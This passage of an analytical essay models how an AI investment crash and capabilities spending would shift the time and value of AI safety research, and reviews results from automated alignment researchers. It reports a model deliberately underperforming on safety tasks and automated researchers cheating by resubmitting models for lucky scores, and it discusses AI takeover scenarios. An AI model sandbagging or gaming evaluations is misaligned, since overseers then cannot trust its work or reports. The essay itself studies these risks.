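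Alphabet alone has committed to pay $1.08 trillion under contracts that run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). But Todd thinks his point about steady revenue has weakened, since companies now pay for more of their compute with debt. Of the five big spenders examined in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), only Microsoft had operating cash flow that exceeded its capital spending in the third quarter. Alphabet's capital spending was 121 percent of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). A company that depends on investors for cash has to care what they think of it, so a crash would probably affect spending more now than in 2022.

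Even so, the delay may be modest. UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the data-centre capacity that the United States expects to add in 2028. If additions worldwide fell short by that much and then went back to growing 2.5-fold a year, they would run less than five months behind the old path. Gaining Todd's couple of years would take several years of slower growth, because a single cut, even one that halved every budget, gains five months at most.

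Spending commitments also reduce the time that a lasting slump can give back. In the earlier example of a deadline five years away, ending all growth in spending today added between 2 and 16 years. If two more years of growth are under contract, the gain shrinks to between 1 and 9 years. With the same contracts and a deadline two years away, there would be no gain.

### Reasons a crash might barely move the date

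*Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 forum post, predicts that a falling market would force AI companies to earn profits, and that progress would slow as they moved staff and money from research to products such as customer-service agents. It argues that an AI system that can do AI research is not profitable to build until it leads to something much more powerful. That argument is weaker now, because the coding agents that developers sell to customers also speed up the developers' own research. But a company that needs profits quickly can still cut its research compute.

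A commenter on the post doubted that such changes would affect the outcome much. Google could pay for frontier research out of its other businesses, Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic, and governments afraid of losing a race could then step in. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) similarly predicts that state investment and subsidies would cushion a crash in China, and that American companies would look for defence contracts. However, it describes Chinese developers as favouring small, cheap models and gradual improvement. They could win many customers that way without replacing the American companies at the frontier.

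The same commenter believed that existing hardware and software contain enormous untapped abilities. This is close to the stored-hardware argument, often called the hardware overhang, which goes as follows:

1. Money runs short, and developers stop making their largest training runs larger.
2. Chip makers keep improving their chips, and companies keep buying them to serve customers.
3. Researchers keep finding better methods in small experiments.
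4. When money returns, a developer uses the better chips and methods together in one large run, and skips several of the steps it would otherwise have taken one at a time.

The last step therefore loses some of the time gained in the first. The amount lost can be calculated from the growth rates used earlier: 3.5-fold a year for spending, 1.49-fold for compute per dollar and threefold for algorithms. The table assumes that frontier training stands still for two years and then resumes without needing time to catch up.

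| What happens during the two years | Jump in effective compute on resuming | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods improve at full speed, and budgets return to their old path | about 240 times | none |
| Chips and methods improve at full speed, and budgets return only to their old level | 20 times | 11 months |
| Chips and methods improve at half speed, and budgets return only to their old level | 4.5 times | 17 months |
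| Nothing improves | none | 24 months |

The complete catch-up in the top row requires a twelvefold jump in spending as soon as training resumes, which is hard to imagine just after a crash. The second row is more plausible, but it still assumes that chips and methods improve as though the crash had not happened.

That assumption is doubtful for chips, because chip makers that lose orders build fewer chips and postpone new factories, which leaves less hardware to store. The stored-hardware argument therefore applies better to a legal limit on large training runs, under which companies could keep buying chips for other work, than to a crash. But if a crash bankrupts a data-centre company, its chips still exist, and its creditors may rent them out cheaply.

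Lower investment would also slow the development of new methods. Smaller research budgets would leave less compute for experiments, and researchers limited to small experiments could miss methods whose advantages, like the Transformer's, appear only at scale.

Catching up also takes time. A large training run lasts months, new data centres take longer, and developers usually learn from each run how to do the next, so a developer that tries to skip several sizes at once may waste its first attempt. On balance, the third row seems closest to what a crash would produce, with perhaps a quarter to a third of the gain lost again, though the half speeds in that row are only illustrative.

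### Why the present pace cannot last

The boom could also end without a market fall. If the nine cloud companies' spending kept growing 60 percent a year after 2027, it would pass $6 trillion in 2030, about six times what Quiroz-Gutierrez reports the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year. Long before then, the companies would need huge amounts of outside money. S&P expected six large spenders to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only in 2029, according to 新浪网's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). Unless AI starts to enlarge the whole economy, growth in spending has to slow within a few years.

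Some people conclude that each of the next few years is unusually risky and that each later year will be safer. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If nobody knows how capable a system must be to be dangerous, the chance of reaching that level in a given year is roughly proportional to that year's progress. When progress depends strongly on compute, a year in which spending grows 3.5-fold brings as much progress as about four years of flat spending, so it carries about four times the risk of a single flat year. It carries only 1.4 times the risk if most progress comes from software that improves regardless of budgets.

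The speed-up of 2026 suggests that AI help with research could make this forecast wrong. Progress would slow in later years only if spending leveled off before AI systems could keep progress going by themselves.

### Safety money that falls with AI shares

Safety researchers could use the time a crash would add only if somebody kept paying them, and much of their money comes from fortunes that rise and fall with AI. As far as Todd could tell, Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, still had old investments in Meta, and other donors held stakes in Anthropic. He warned that donors' capital might halve, because other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall at the same time. Anthropic's planned share sale would make stakes in the company easier to turn into donations, but the backlash against AI could delay it, according to a Reuters report relayed in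 Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Some donors hold AI shares so that they will have more money if AI advances quickly, when they expect to need it most, accepting that they will have less if it advances slowly. They call this mission hedging. A reader of Todd's essay compared it to climate donors investing in oil, and worried that people who expect to get rich from AI will be slow to support stopping it. Todd shared some of that unease, but calculated that if AI companies grow from 5 percent of the stock market to more than half, a donor who holds the whole market gives up about 90 percent of the return from holding AI shares alone. Another reader suggested that anyone very pessimistic about safety should do the opposite and hold assets that gain when AI shares fall, so that they have money to spend if a crash leaves more time for safety research.

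Public concern about AI might fade if investment fell. Todd expected that after a crash people would call anyone who had warned about AI an alarmist, and that new laws would be harder to pass for some years. That has not happened so far in 2026, when public hostility to data centres helped cause the fall in share prices. It could still happen if a long slump makes AI seem less important.

Suppose a crash doubles the remaining time from five years to ten and halves the safety field from 1,000 researchers to 500. Total effort is 5,000 researcher-years either way, so coverage does not improve, and under logarithmic returns an additional researcher-year is as valuable as before. The result changes if the field would have grown without the crash, for example at the rate of g = 0.25 used earlier.

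| Case | Remaining time | Researchers at the start | Growth of the field | Total researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom continues | 5 years | 1,000 | none | 5,000 |
| Crash | 10 years | 500 | none | 5,000 |
| Boom continues | 5 years | 1,000 | g = 0.25 | 10,000 |
| Crash, and growth resumes at once | 10 years | 500 | g = 0.25 | 22,400 |
| Crash, and growth stops | 10 years | 500 | none | 5,000 |

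If the field of AI safety is growing, a crash in AI investment could more than double the total amount of safety research or cut it in half, depending on whether donors and recruits come back.

Doubling the time is also a generous assumption, because even under strong dependence on compute, growth in capabilities spending would have to drop from 3.5-fold a year to about 1.5-fold and stay there for the full ten years. With η between 0.05 and 0.3, a crash that halved both budgets would increase the remaining time by only 4 to 23 percent, and coverage would fall by 38 to 48 percent.

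## What less time does to safety research

Coverage counts researcher-years, so it treats 1,000 people working for one year as equal to 100 people working for ten. Nate Soares thinks the most important safety research doesn't work like this. In his toy model, four pieces of the work take 25 years each, however many people work on them. A field with 26 years left therefore fails if capabilities spending cuts that to 24, even if the field finishes everything else.

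Coverage misses this failure. A hundred people working for 24 years put in 2,400 person-years, more than twice the 1,000 that the model requires. A field that finishes in time has to meet two conditions:

E ≥ W and T ≥ L.

As before, E is total effort, W is the work needed and T is the remaining time. L is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step can start only after the previous one is finished. Money and recruits can raise E, but they don't help meet the second condition.

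### Which safety research has to happen in order

Soares thinks research on the behaviour of existing systems is the easiest to divide, because many people can make observations at once. He can imagine a large number of people working out how the first artificial mind thinks, if they had good enough tools for looking inside AI systems. The clearest case of serial research is theory, which includes understanding what minds and optimisation are and finding the right concepts to describe them. He places much current research between the two.

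Soares's evidence comes from the history of mathematics and physics, where fields often developed around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation learned those concepts well enough to see the problems and was young enough to try something else. If safety research needs three such generational changes, five years will be too short no matter how many people join, and Soares considers even 25 years fast.

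He has also noticed that the leading researchers in alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, rarely speed each other up. A newcomer with strong ideas usually starts a new line of work. If every line took exactly 30 years to succeed, a tenth researcher would not bring the answer any sooner. But if each line could take from 10 to 50 years, a single researcher would need 30 on average, while the fastest of nine would need an average of only 14. Extra people can therefore shorten the wait by making it more likely that one line succeeds quickly, if others recognise the right answer when somebody finds it.

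One reader of Soares' note objected that engineers are much better than mathematicians at dividing up their work, and pointed to how fast technology advances in wartime. Another replied that engineers can divide up a problem only after somebody has found a way to solve it in principle, which nobody has done for alignment. That reply is stronger for systems far more capable than people, since researchers already have methods to reduce the everyday failures of current systems.

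A more serious problem is that the model's result depends heavily on its toy figures. Losing two years would do no harm if 60 were left, or if only five were, because the 25-year pieces would already be out of reach. Some forecasts are now even shorter. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). On a timeline that short, Soares' model, taken literally, implies that further capabilities spending is harmless, because safety research would already have failed.

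It is more sensible to treat L as unknown. Suppose it lies between 1 and 100 years, with equal probability for each doubling. The chance that T years are enough is then ln T / ln 100. Cutting 26 years to 24 lowers that chance by less than 2 percentage points, from 71 to 69 percent, while cutting five years to three lowers it by 11 points, from 35 to 24 percent. A lost year therefore lowers the chance more when few years are left, but without the sudden drop in the toy model. Starting from five years, a tenfold rise in capabilities spending would lower the chance from 35 percent to 32 percent if η is 0.05, and to 20 percent if η is 0.3.

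Safety research might also succeed without a deep theory. Some of Soares' readers hope that researchers can find practical methods good enough for the next generation of AI systems, and that those systems can then help find methods for the generation after. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned, which is some evidence that this approach can work, but he remains very worried about future models. If this approach is enough, no single chain of research has to last 25 years, but researchers still need time at each generation to learn what works before the next one arrives.

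### Early work on the wrong problem

Some safety research has to be done in sequence, which is a reason to start early. But in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) gives a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. People see distant problems poorly, so someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, that ordinary AI research would have dealt with the problem anyway, or that later tools make the problem easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

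Four other considerations favour early work:

- Course setting: it is better to correct a field's direction before it trains many specialists in the wrong subject.
- Self-improvement: training and better organisation pay off in every later year.
- Growth: an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some research has to pass through many stages, as in Soares' model.

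Ord was least sure of serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. If the longest sequence in safety research takes two years, a field with five years left could lose three and still finish it, though it would lose a great deal of total effort.

In 2014 Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on direction, training and growth, and leaving most specific research for later. A commenter replied that concrete research is itself a good way to attract recruits and learn which problems matter. When Ord's essay resurfaced on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, one reader thought the movement should have invested even more in growth, because it had too few talented people for the biggest problems.

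An earlier deadline weakens the case for preparation such as training. Suppose that a year of training makes a researcher 25 percent more productive afterwards. With ten years left, a researcher who spends one year training does 11.25 years' worth of work in the other nine. With five years left, the training only breaks even, and with three, the researcher loses half a year of work. If a field trains and recruits for a deadline ten years away and then finds that it has three years, it loses seven years and most of the benefit of its preparation.

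How well safety researchers can foresee the problems dangerous AI systems will pose depends more on how different those systems will be from today's than on how many years away they are. Faster progress therefore lets researchers understand the problems sooner, but leaves them less time to use that understanding.

### Whether capabilities spending pays the time back

People often defend capabilities work by arguing that it makes up for the lost time in other ways. It gives safety researchers more realistic systems to study and AI workers to help them, and visible progress attracts funding and attention. Soares answers that the last stretch might contain many researcher-years but very few calendar years, so it would supply the wrong kind of work. There is also reason to doubt that these benefits fully replace even the lost researcher-years.

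To see why, divide the path from today's AI systems to dangerous ones into levels of capability. The useful work that researchers do while the best systems are at one level is their effort per year, times their productivity, times the years spent at that level. If progress moves at v levels a year, each level lasts 1/v years. The total before the deadline is therefore

Q = the sum, over all levels, of (effort × productivity / v).

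Doubling v at every level halves Q. This is true even if researchers do nearly all their useful work near the end, because the final levels also pass twice as fast.

The table assumes five levels that normally last a year each and a constant field of 1,000 researchers. Productivity is 1 unit per researcher-year at the first two levels, then rises to 2, 4 and 8 at the next three as the systems become more realistic to study.

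| Pace of progress | Years to the deadline | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| One level a year | 5 | 16,000 units |
| All levels pass twice as fast | 2.5 | 8,000 units |
| Only the first three pass twice as fast | 3.5 | 14,000 units |
| Only the last two pass twice as fast | 4 | 10,000 units |
| The first three take two years in all, the last two take three | 5 | about 20,700 units |

Three quarters of the useful work happens at the last two levels, so speeding those up does the most harm, although it removes only one year. The bottom row is the best case for capabilities work. It corresponds to the argument that developers should avoid "capability overhangs" by getting as much as possible out of existing systems now, so that progress is less sudden later. The AI safety company Conjecture rejects this argument and thinks its downsides are much greater than they may appear. In the formula, the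 argument works only if early progress slows down the later levels. The earlier estimates suggest that it does so only partly. A crash would later lose perhaps a quarter to a third of the time it gained, and early spending also pays for the AI systems that speed up later research.

Conjecture also criticises Christiano's argument that advancing capabilities matters little if others would soon do the same work. That argument is about whether one researcher's contribution changes v at all, so it can hold for a single person without holding for a whole industry's budget.

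Capabilities spending could raise the effort and productivity of safety research as well as v, the speed of capabilities progress. If effort is proportional to v^m and productivity to v^n, total useful work is proportional to v^(m + n − 1). Faster progress therefore avoids reducing that work only if m + n is at least 1. If the sum is 0.5, doubling the speed removes 29 percent of the work.

Having better systems to study does not help pass this test, because researchers on a slower path get the same systems and have longer with each one. The extra productivity researchers get from better systems depends on capability level, which the table already includes, so n stays at 0.

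The amount of AI labour available each year also depends mostly on the capability level. If compute drives progress, reaching a given level takes roughly the same number of chips on the fast path as on the slow one. Developers can then run about as many AI researchers per year on either path, but for fewer years on the fast one. The earlier example, in which AI systems did 20 units of safety work whenever the deadline came, holds only if spending brings the last stretch forward without shortening it. Developers could make up for faster progress by giving safety research a larger share of their compute, but higher spending doesn't guarantee that they will.

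The most promising way for faster progress to make up for lost research time is by attracting money and attention to safety, because people may respond to the speed of progress as well as to its level. There is already some commercial interest. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) reports that the leading labs are building or buying tasks for training AI systems in safety research, and that at least two small data companies specialise in them. But new people take time to arrive and learn the work. If the field's growth depends on calendar time, m is negative, because faster progress reaches each capability level while the field is smaller. In the earlier example, halving the time from eight years to four therefore reduced a growing field's total effort by 73 percent.

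Scores on Anthropic's ability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. To do as much work at each level of ability as it used to, the safety field would need to produce research 1.9 times as fast, through more people, higher productivity, or both. At the field's past growth of 40 percent a year, hiring alone would take nearly two years to achieve that. AI systems that do safety research could achieve it much sooner, if they are good at the work.

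### What AI researchers have done for safety

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an experiment in which a weak model trains a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. They cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

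The best method in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* worked fairly well on new kinds of task, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried only one method in that test, and they suspect they failed to get strong enough signals from the larger model. They also note that such methods tend to exploit features of the models and data on which the automated researchers found them.

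Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of AI researchers could in principle compress months of human work into hours. In their own results, however, copies of the AI soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress unless each received a different starting point. More copies therefore don't automatically mean more lines of research, and the same limit applies to capabilities research.

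*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten known problems, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Teams of five automated researchers looked for ways to train these problems out of small open models, using one chip for about half an hour per attempt. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of the problems. The automated teams beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

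The comparison is biased in favour of the AI teams, because the people could not test and revise their proposals, and each AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The methods also worked on a test the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, which is better evidence. Giving the AI researchers human ideas to start from made no difference to their results.

The same experiment included a test closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten chosen problems, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether such improvements last through long further training on other tasks.

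These AI researchers cost $22 an hour. At that rate, the $133 million that eleven American safety organisations spent in 2025 would buy about six million hours, equivalent to 3,000 people working full-time for a year. The whole field had about 1,100 people. For problems where results can be scored reliably, AI labour could soon remove any shortage of researchers, and an earlier deadline would then matter much less. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the bottleneck instead.

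### Whether safety or capabilities research gains more

AI help speeds up capabilities research as well as safety research. If it makes capabilities progress A times as fast and safety research S times as productive, the amount of safety work done at each level of capability changes by a factor of S/A. If A is larger than S, less safety work gets done at each level, even when S is large.

AI already seems to have a large effect on researchers in general. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. One researcher at METR infers from this in a note that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the estimate doesn't separate safety researchers from the rest.

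One advantage of safety research is that many of its experiments are small. Capabilities progress depends more on compute, and METR's earlier guess was that it only doubles when researchers become 3.5 times as productive. If safety researchers could turn the same help into 3.5 times as much useful work, S/A would be 1.75, and they would get more done at each level than before.

The main disadvantage for safety research is poor feedback. A capabilities researcher can train a model and quickly test whether it improved. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that alignment researchers can't safely give a dangerous system the chance to cause harm and see what it does. They have to judge from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues say that people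 are often bad at such judgements, so training AI systems on human approval teaches them to make mistakes that reviewers overlook. Safety assessments could then be convincing and wrong even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone.

They also warn that studies by similar AI systems tend to share the same errors. Under a standard formula, if any two studies' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n studies carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, ten studies are equivalent to about five independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to only about ten. The value of 0.1 is invented, but any fixed positive correlation limits the total information that more studies can provide.

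Cheating is a more immediate problem. Chen and colleagues caught it in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts. Most cases involved AI researchers resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and none of these attempts became a reported result. But frmsaul notes that OpenAI caught one of its most capable models, GPT-6 Astra, deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. A model that does this would lower S while leaving A unchanged.

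Whether AI takes over safety research later than capabilities research depends on the kind of safety work. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI systems to take over alignment experiments at about the same time as capabilities research, since both need nearly the same skills. He expects conceptual work, such as deciding what to measure and what alignment should mean, to be harder to automate because progress is hard to verify. According to frmsaul, benchmarks already exist for AI systems that do capabilities research, but those for safety research cover only parts of it.

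Suppose that capabilities progress doubles in speed, while experimental safety work becomes 3.5 times as productive and conceptual work only 1.2 times. Researchers then have half as long at each level of capability, so they do 1.75 times as much experimental work there as before but only 0.6 times as much conceptual work. If safety needs both, the extra experiments can't make up for the lost conceptual work. These figures are illustrative, but the evidence so far supports the assumption that experimental work speeds up more, since the successes of 2026 all came on problems with a score to improve.

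AI systems might shorten serial research as well, since a new model can reexamine a field's concepts without waiting a generation. But some experiments can't go much faster. Chen and colleagues expect that harder alignment failures may show up only when AI systems work for days at a time, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. They therefore think alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities even when AI systems do the research on both.

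In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research has time to keep up, Scientific American reported. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving one another. In the formula's terms, most of the useful work would then have to happen at the levels where v is highest.

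## Whether extra safety work is worth more when time is short

According to the deadline argument, each extra unit of safety research is worth more if less research gets done before the deadline. Whether this is true depends on how returns diminish. A field that lost nine tenths of its work would be far more neglected, but one more researcher could still achieve less than before.

The growing field described earlier does 25.6 units of work in eight years, 6.9 in four and 2.6 in two. If eight years are left and capabilities spending quadruples, the remaining time stays at eight years when η is 0, falls to four when η is 0.5 and falls to two when η is 1. Under logarithmic returns, one more unit of safety work is then worth the same as before in the first case, 3.7 times as much in the second and 9.8 times as much in the third.

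The last figure comes from applying the logarithmic rule outside the range where it works. Under that rule, each halving of effort lowers the chance of success by the same amount, so enough halvings would push the chance below zero. Cotton-Barratt, who derived the rule for problems of unknown difficulty, offers it only as an approximation over a limited range.

### When success is almost out of reach

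A curve that flattens at both ends avoids this problem. Let P be the chance that safety research succeeds in time, and let the odds of success be

P / (1 − P) = (E / 25.6)^m.

The field then has an even chance if it gets its full eight years. The exponent m sets how steeply the odds rise with total work. Doubling the work doubles the odds if m is 1 and quadruples them if m is 2. The even chance and both values of m are illustrative.

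| Time left | Chance of success, m = 1 | Value of one more unit, m = 1 | Chance of success, m = 2 | Value of one more unit, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 50 percent | 1 | 50 percent | 1 |
| 4 years | 21 percent | 2.5 | 7 percent | 0.94 |
| 2 years | 9 percent | 3.3 | 1 percent | 0.40 |

The slope of the curve explains the difference:

marginal value = m × P × (1 − P) / E.

The logarithmic rule has the same 1/E, which measures neglect, and with two years left it is 9.8 times its old size whatever m is. The new part, P × (1 − P), is largest when the chance of success is even and shrinks towards zero as success becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible. If m is 1, P × (1 − P) falls to a third of its old size, so extra work is worth 3.3 times as much as before. If m is 2, it falls to a twenty-fifth, so extra work is worth only 0.4 times as much. When a field has a 1 percent chance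 of success, a little more work raises that chance only slightly, however few other people are working on the problem.

Under the same formula, losing a little time makes extra work more valuable whenever P is above (1 − 1/m)/2. That threshold is zero if m is 1, 25 percent if m is 2 and 33 percent if m is 3, and it never reaches 50 percent. So if a field is more likely than not to succeed, a slightly earlier deadline always raises the value of extra work. The essay *Success without dignity* argues that AI safety is not stuck at the bottom of the success curve and that things could go many different ways, which is when extra effort matters most.

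The field's initial chance of success can matter more than the steepness. With m still at 2, cutting the time from eight years to two makes an extra unit of safety work worth 8.5 times as much if the field had a 90 percent chance with eight years, but only about an eighth as much if it had a 10 percent chance.

The earlier estimates of η also imply a much smaller cut than from eight years to two. With η between 0.05 and 0.3, quadrupling capabilities spending shortens eight years to between 5.3 and 7.5. If the chance of success starts at 50 percent, an extra unit of safety work is then worth 1.2 to 2 times as much when m is 1, and 1.1 to 1.3 times as much when m is 2. The last step of the deadline argument therefore holds for the shifts that spending plausibly causes, although the increase may be small. It can still fail if the starting chance is low. At 10 percent, with m equal to 2, the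 extra unit is worth only 0.5 to 0.9 times as much.

The faster the field grows, the more the results depend on which assumption is used. The next table compares two years with eight, and assumes that each field has an even chance of success once it has done the total work it would do in eight years.

| Growth of the safety field | Logarithmic | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.89 |
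| 28 percent a year (g = 0.25) | 9.8 | 3.3 | 0.40 |
| 40 percent a year | 14.3 | 3.5 | 0.28 |

A fast-growing field loses more work when time is short. Under logarithmic returns, this larger loss makes each unit of the remaining work worth more. If m is 2, the loss moves the field further down the flat part of the curve, where extra work adds little.

### How well anyone knows the difficulty

Much therefore depends on m, which nobody can measure directly. Cotton-Barratt offers a way to reason about it by assuming that each research problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the amount of work needed to solve it, and that doing less than that gains nothing. The chance of success is then the chance that the difficulty is lower than the work done, and m describes how precisely people know the difficulty. Someone with an m of 2 is 80 percent sure that the work needed lies within a factor of three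 of 25.6 units, while an m of 1 widens that range to a factor of nine.

Cotton-Barratt's rough test for deep ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty gets more than a 30 percent probability. The curve used here passes that test only if m is about 0.54 or less. At 0.54, an extra unit of work with two years left is worth 6.9 times as much as one with eight years left. People who have no idea how hard AI safety is should therefore expect extra work to become much more valuable as time runs short. They would need to know quite a lot about the difficulty to conclude the opposite.

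This disagreement came up earlier in slightly different terms. In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) advised safety researchers to focus on cases where AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or less, because so little other work would get done in those cases. In 2017 a reader asked whether this advice depended on where the field stood on an S-shaped curve. Another participant replied that the curve justified only a modest adjustment, since no argument about the problem's difficulty was very robust. They found an S-curve plausible if its horizontal axis was logarithmic, but thought extra work would then probably achieve more towards the left of the curve than in the middle. In their view, believing in an S-curve on an ordinary scale would require a very good understanding of the problem and good reason to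 trust that understanding.

*How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, compares the difficulty of alignment with that of two earlier engineering achievements, using language models to estimate the work behind each. Making steam engines reasonably safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. The essay judges alignment harder than making steam engines safe and probably easier than the rocketry. If 15,000 and 3.5 million person-years mark the ends of an 80 percent range for the work alignment needs, m is about 0.8.

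But the essay also gives a guess that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done, after 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work. That implies a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years and, if read as another 80 percent range, an m of about 1.6. In the running example, an extra unit with two years left is worth 4.6 times the baseline on the wider range and 0.9 times on the narrower one. I put more weight on the wider range because the essay describes the 10 percent as a gut feeling.

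Safety may also consist of several problems, in which case how many of them must be solved matters as much as m. Suppose there are two independent problems, each with an m of 1 and an even chance of being solved after eight years, and researchers divide their time equally between them. If safety requires solving both, an extra unit of work with two years left is worth 0.6 times the baseline. If solving either one is enough, it is worth 6 times the baseline. Someone who sees many alternative routes to safe AI therefore has more reason to work on a short deadline than someone who thinks many things all have to go right.

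A known minimum amount of work has a similar effect to a list of requirements. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines a radically uncertain part with a repetitive part that is certain to take 1,000 units of work. The task can't be completed with less than that, so the logarithmic rule fails at the low end. *How hard a problem is alignment* predicts a long final stage of painstaking checking even after researchers basically know what to do. If that stage can't be skipped, very short deadlines are worse than a smooth curve suggests.

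Wide uncertainty about a problem's difficulty also limits how much anyone should expect to achieve. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) points out that people sometimes reason that the world will narrowly fail to solve a problem, so their own push will decide the outcome. Suppose the field will do 10,000 researcher-years of work and a campaign could add 2,000. If the problem takes exactly 11,000, the campaign makes the difference between failure and success. If it could take anything from 1,000 to 1,000,000, with equal probability for each doubling, the campaign raises the chance of success by less than 3 percentage points.

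Cotton-Barratt replied that a single best guess can also mislead in the other direction. Someone who is sure that the problem takes 20,000 researcher-years would see no point in the campaign and would ignore the possibility that the problem is easier than it looks. That possibility is the best reason for working on very short deadlines, because the extra work matters in cases where safety turns out to be fairly easy, and those cases may not be rare.

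On a steep curve, a large increase in work can be worthwhile even when a small one isn't. With two years left and m at 2, one more unit raises the chance of success by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2 points at the eight-year baseline. Quadrupling the field's total work raises the chance from 1 to 14 percent, an average of 1.7 points per unit. A single researcher considering only the next unit might choose other work, while a government able to quadruple the whole field would gain almost as much per unit as it would have with eight years left. However, the government would have to find and train the additional researchers very quickly.

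### Comparing 2027, 2035 and 2045

So far success has had the same value whenever it comes. Forethought drops that assumption in its comparison of three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Preventing AI systems from taking over is worth more if the world that survives is likely to go well, and Forethought's two authors each estimated how likely that is. They multiplied four probabilities:

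- that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources;
- that no other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, does lasting damage;
- that enough of the people with power have good values, or would reach them after reflection;
- that society doesn't settle on bad ideas too early or fail to reconcile competing values.

| Full automation of AI research | First author | Second author |
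|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

On these figures, avoiding a takeover is worth 29 percent more in 2035 than in 2027 according to one author, and 54 percent more according to the other. Cutting the risk by about 1.3 or 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case therefore does as much good as cutting it by one point in the 2035 case. Avoiding a takeover is worth less with a 2027 arrival mainly because a fast transition makes a seizure of power more likely. It is also worth less with a 2045 arrival, mainly because the authors expect China to have more influence by then and consider extreme concentration of power more likely under Chinese leadership.

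The two authors' estimates of how well things will go differ by a factor of four or five, so their agreement on the order of the dates is fairly weak evidence. They say they could have ranked 2027 first with a slightly different model, or if they had done the same exercise on another day. The first author's column also seems to contain a mistake. Her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, and correcting this would lower the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93 percent to about 75 percent. It would hardly affect the comparison of 2035 with 2027.

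An adjustment of 29 to 54 percent is small next to the uncertainty about returns. An extra unit of work with two years left might reduce risk 3.3 times as much as it would with eight, which is well above the threshold even after the adjustment, or only 0.4 times as much, which is below the threshold even without it.

Forethought leaves out the probability of each date, which anyone choosing between them has to add. Cotton-Barratt included it in 2015. In his first model, work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival. In his second, where work today attracts more work later, work on late arrival was about 50% more valuable. He concluded that neither case was orders of magnitude better than the other, and that an unusually good opportunity in one could beat a typical one in the other.

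Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* gives a newer set of weights. It starts from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will be made: 15 percent of their importance falls before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent later. It then assumes that work is worth three times as much if those decisions come before 2029 as if they come in 2029–2036, and a third as much if they come after 2036. With those weights, the years before 2029 account for 44 percent of the total.

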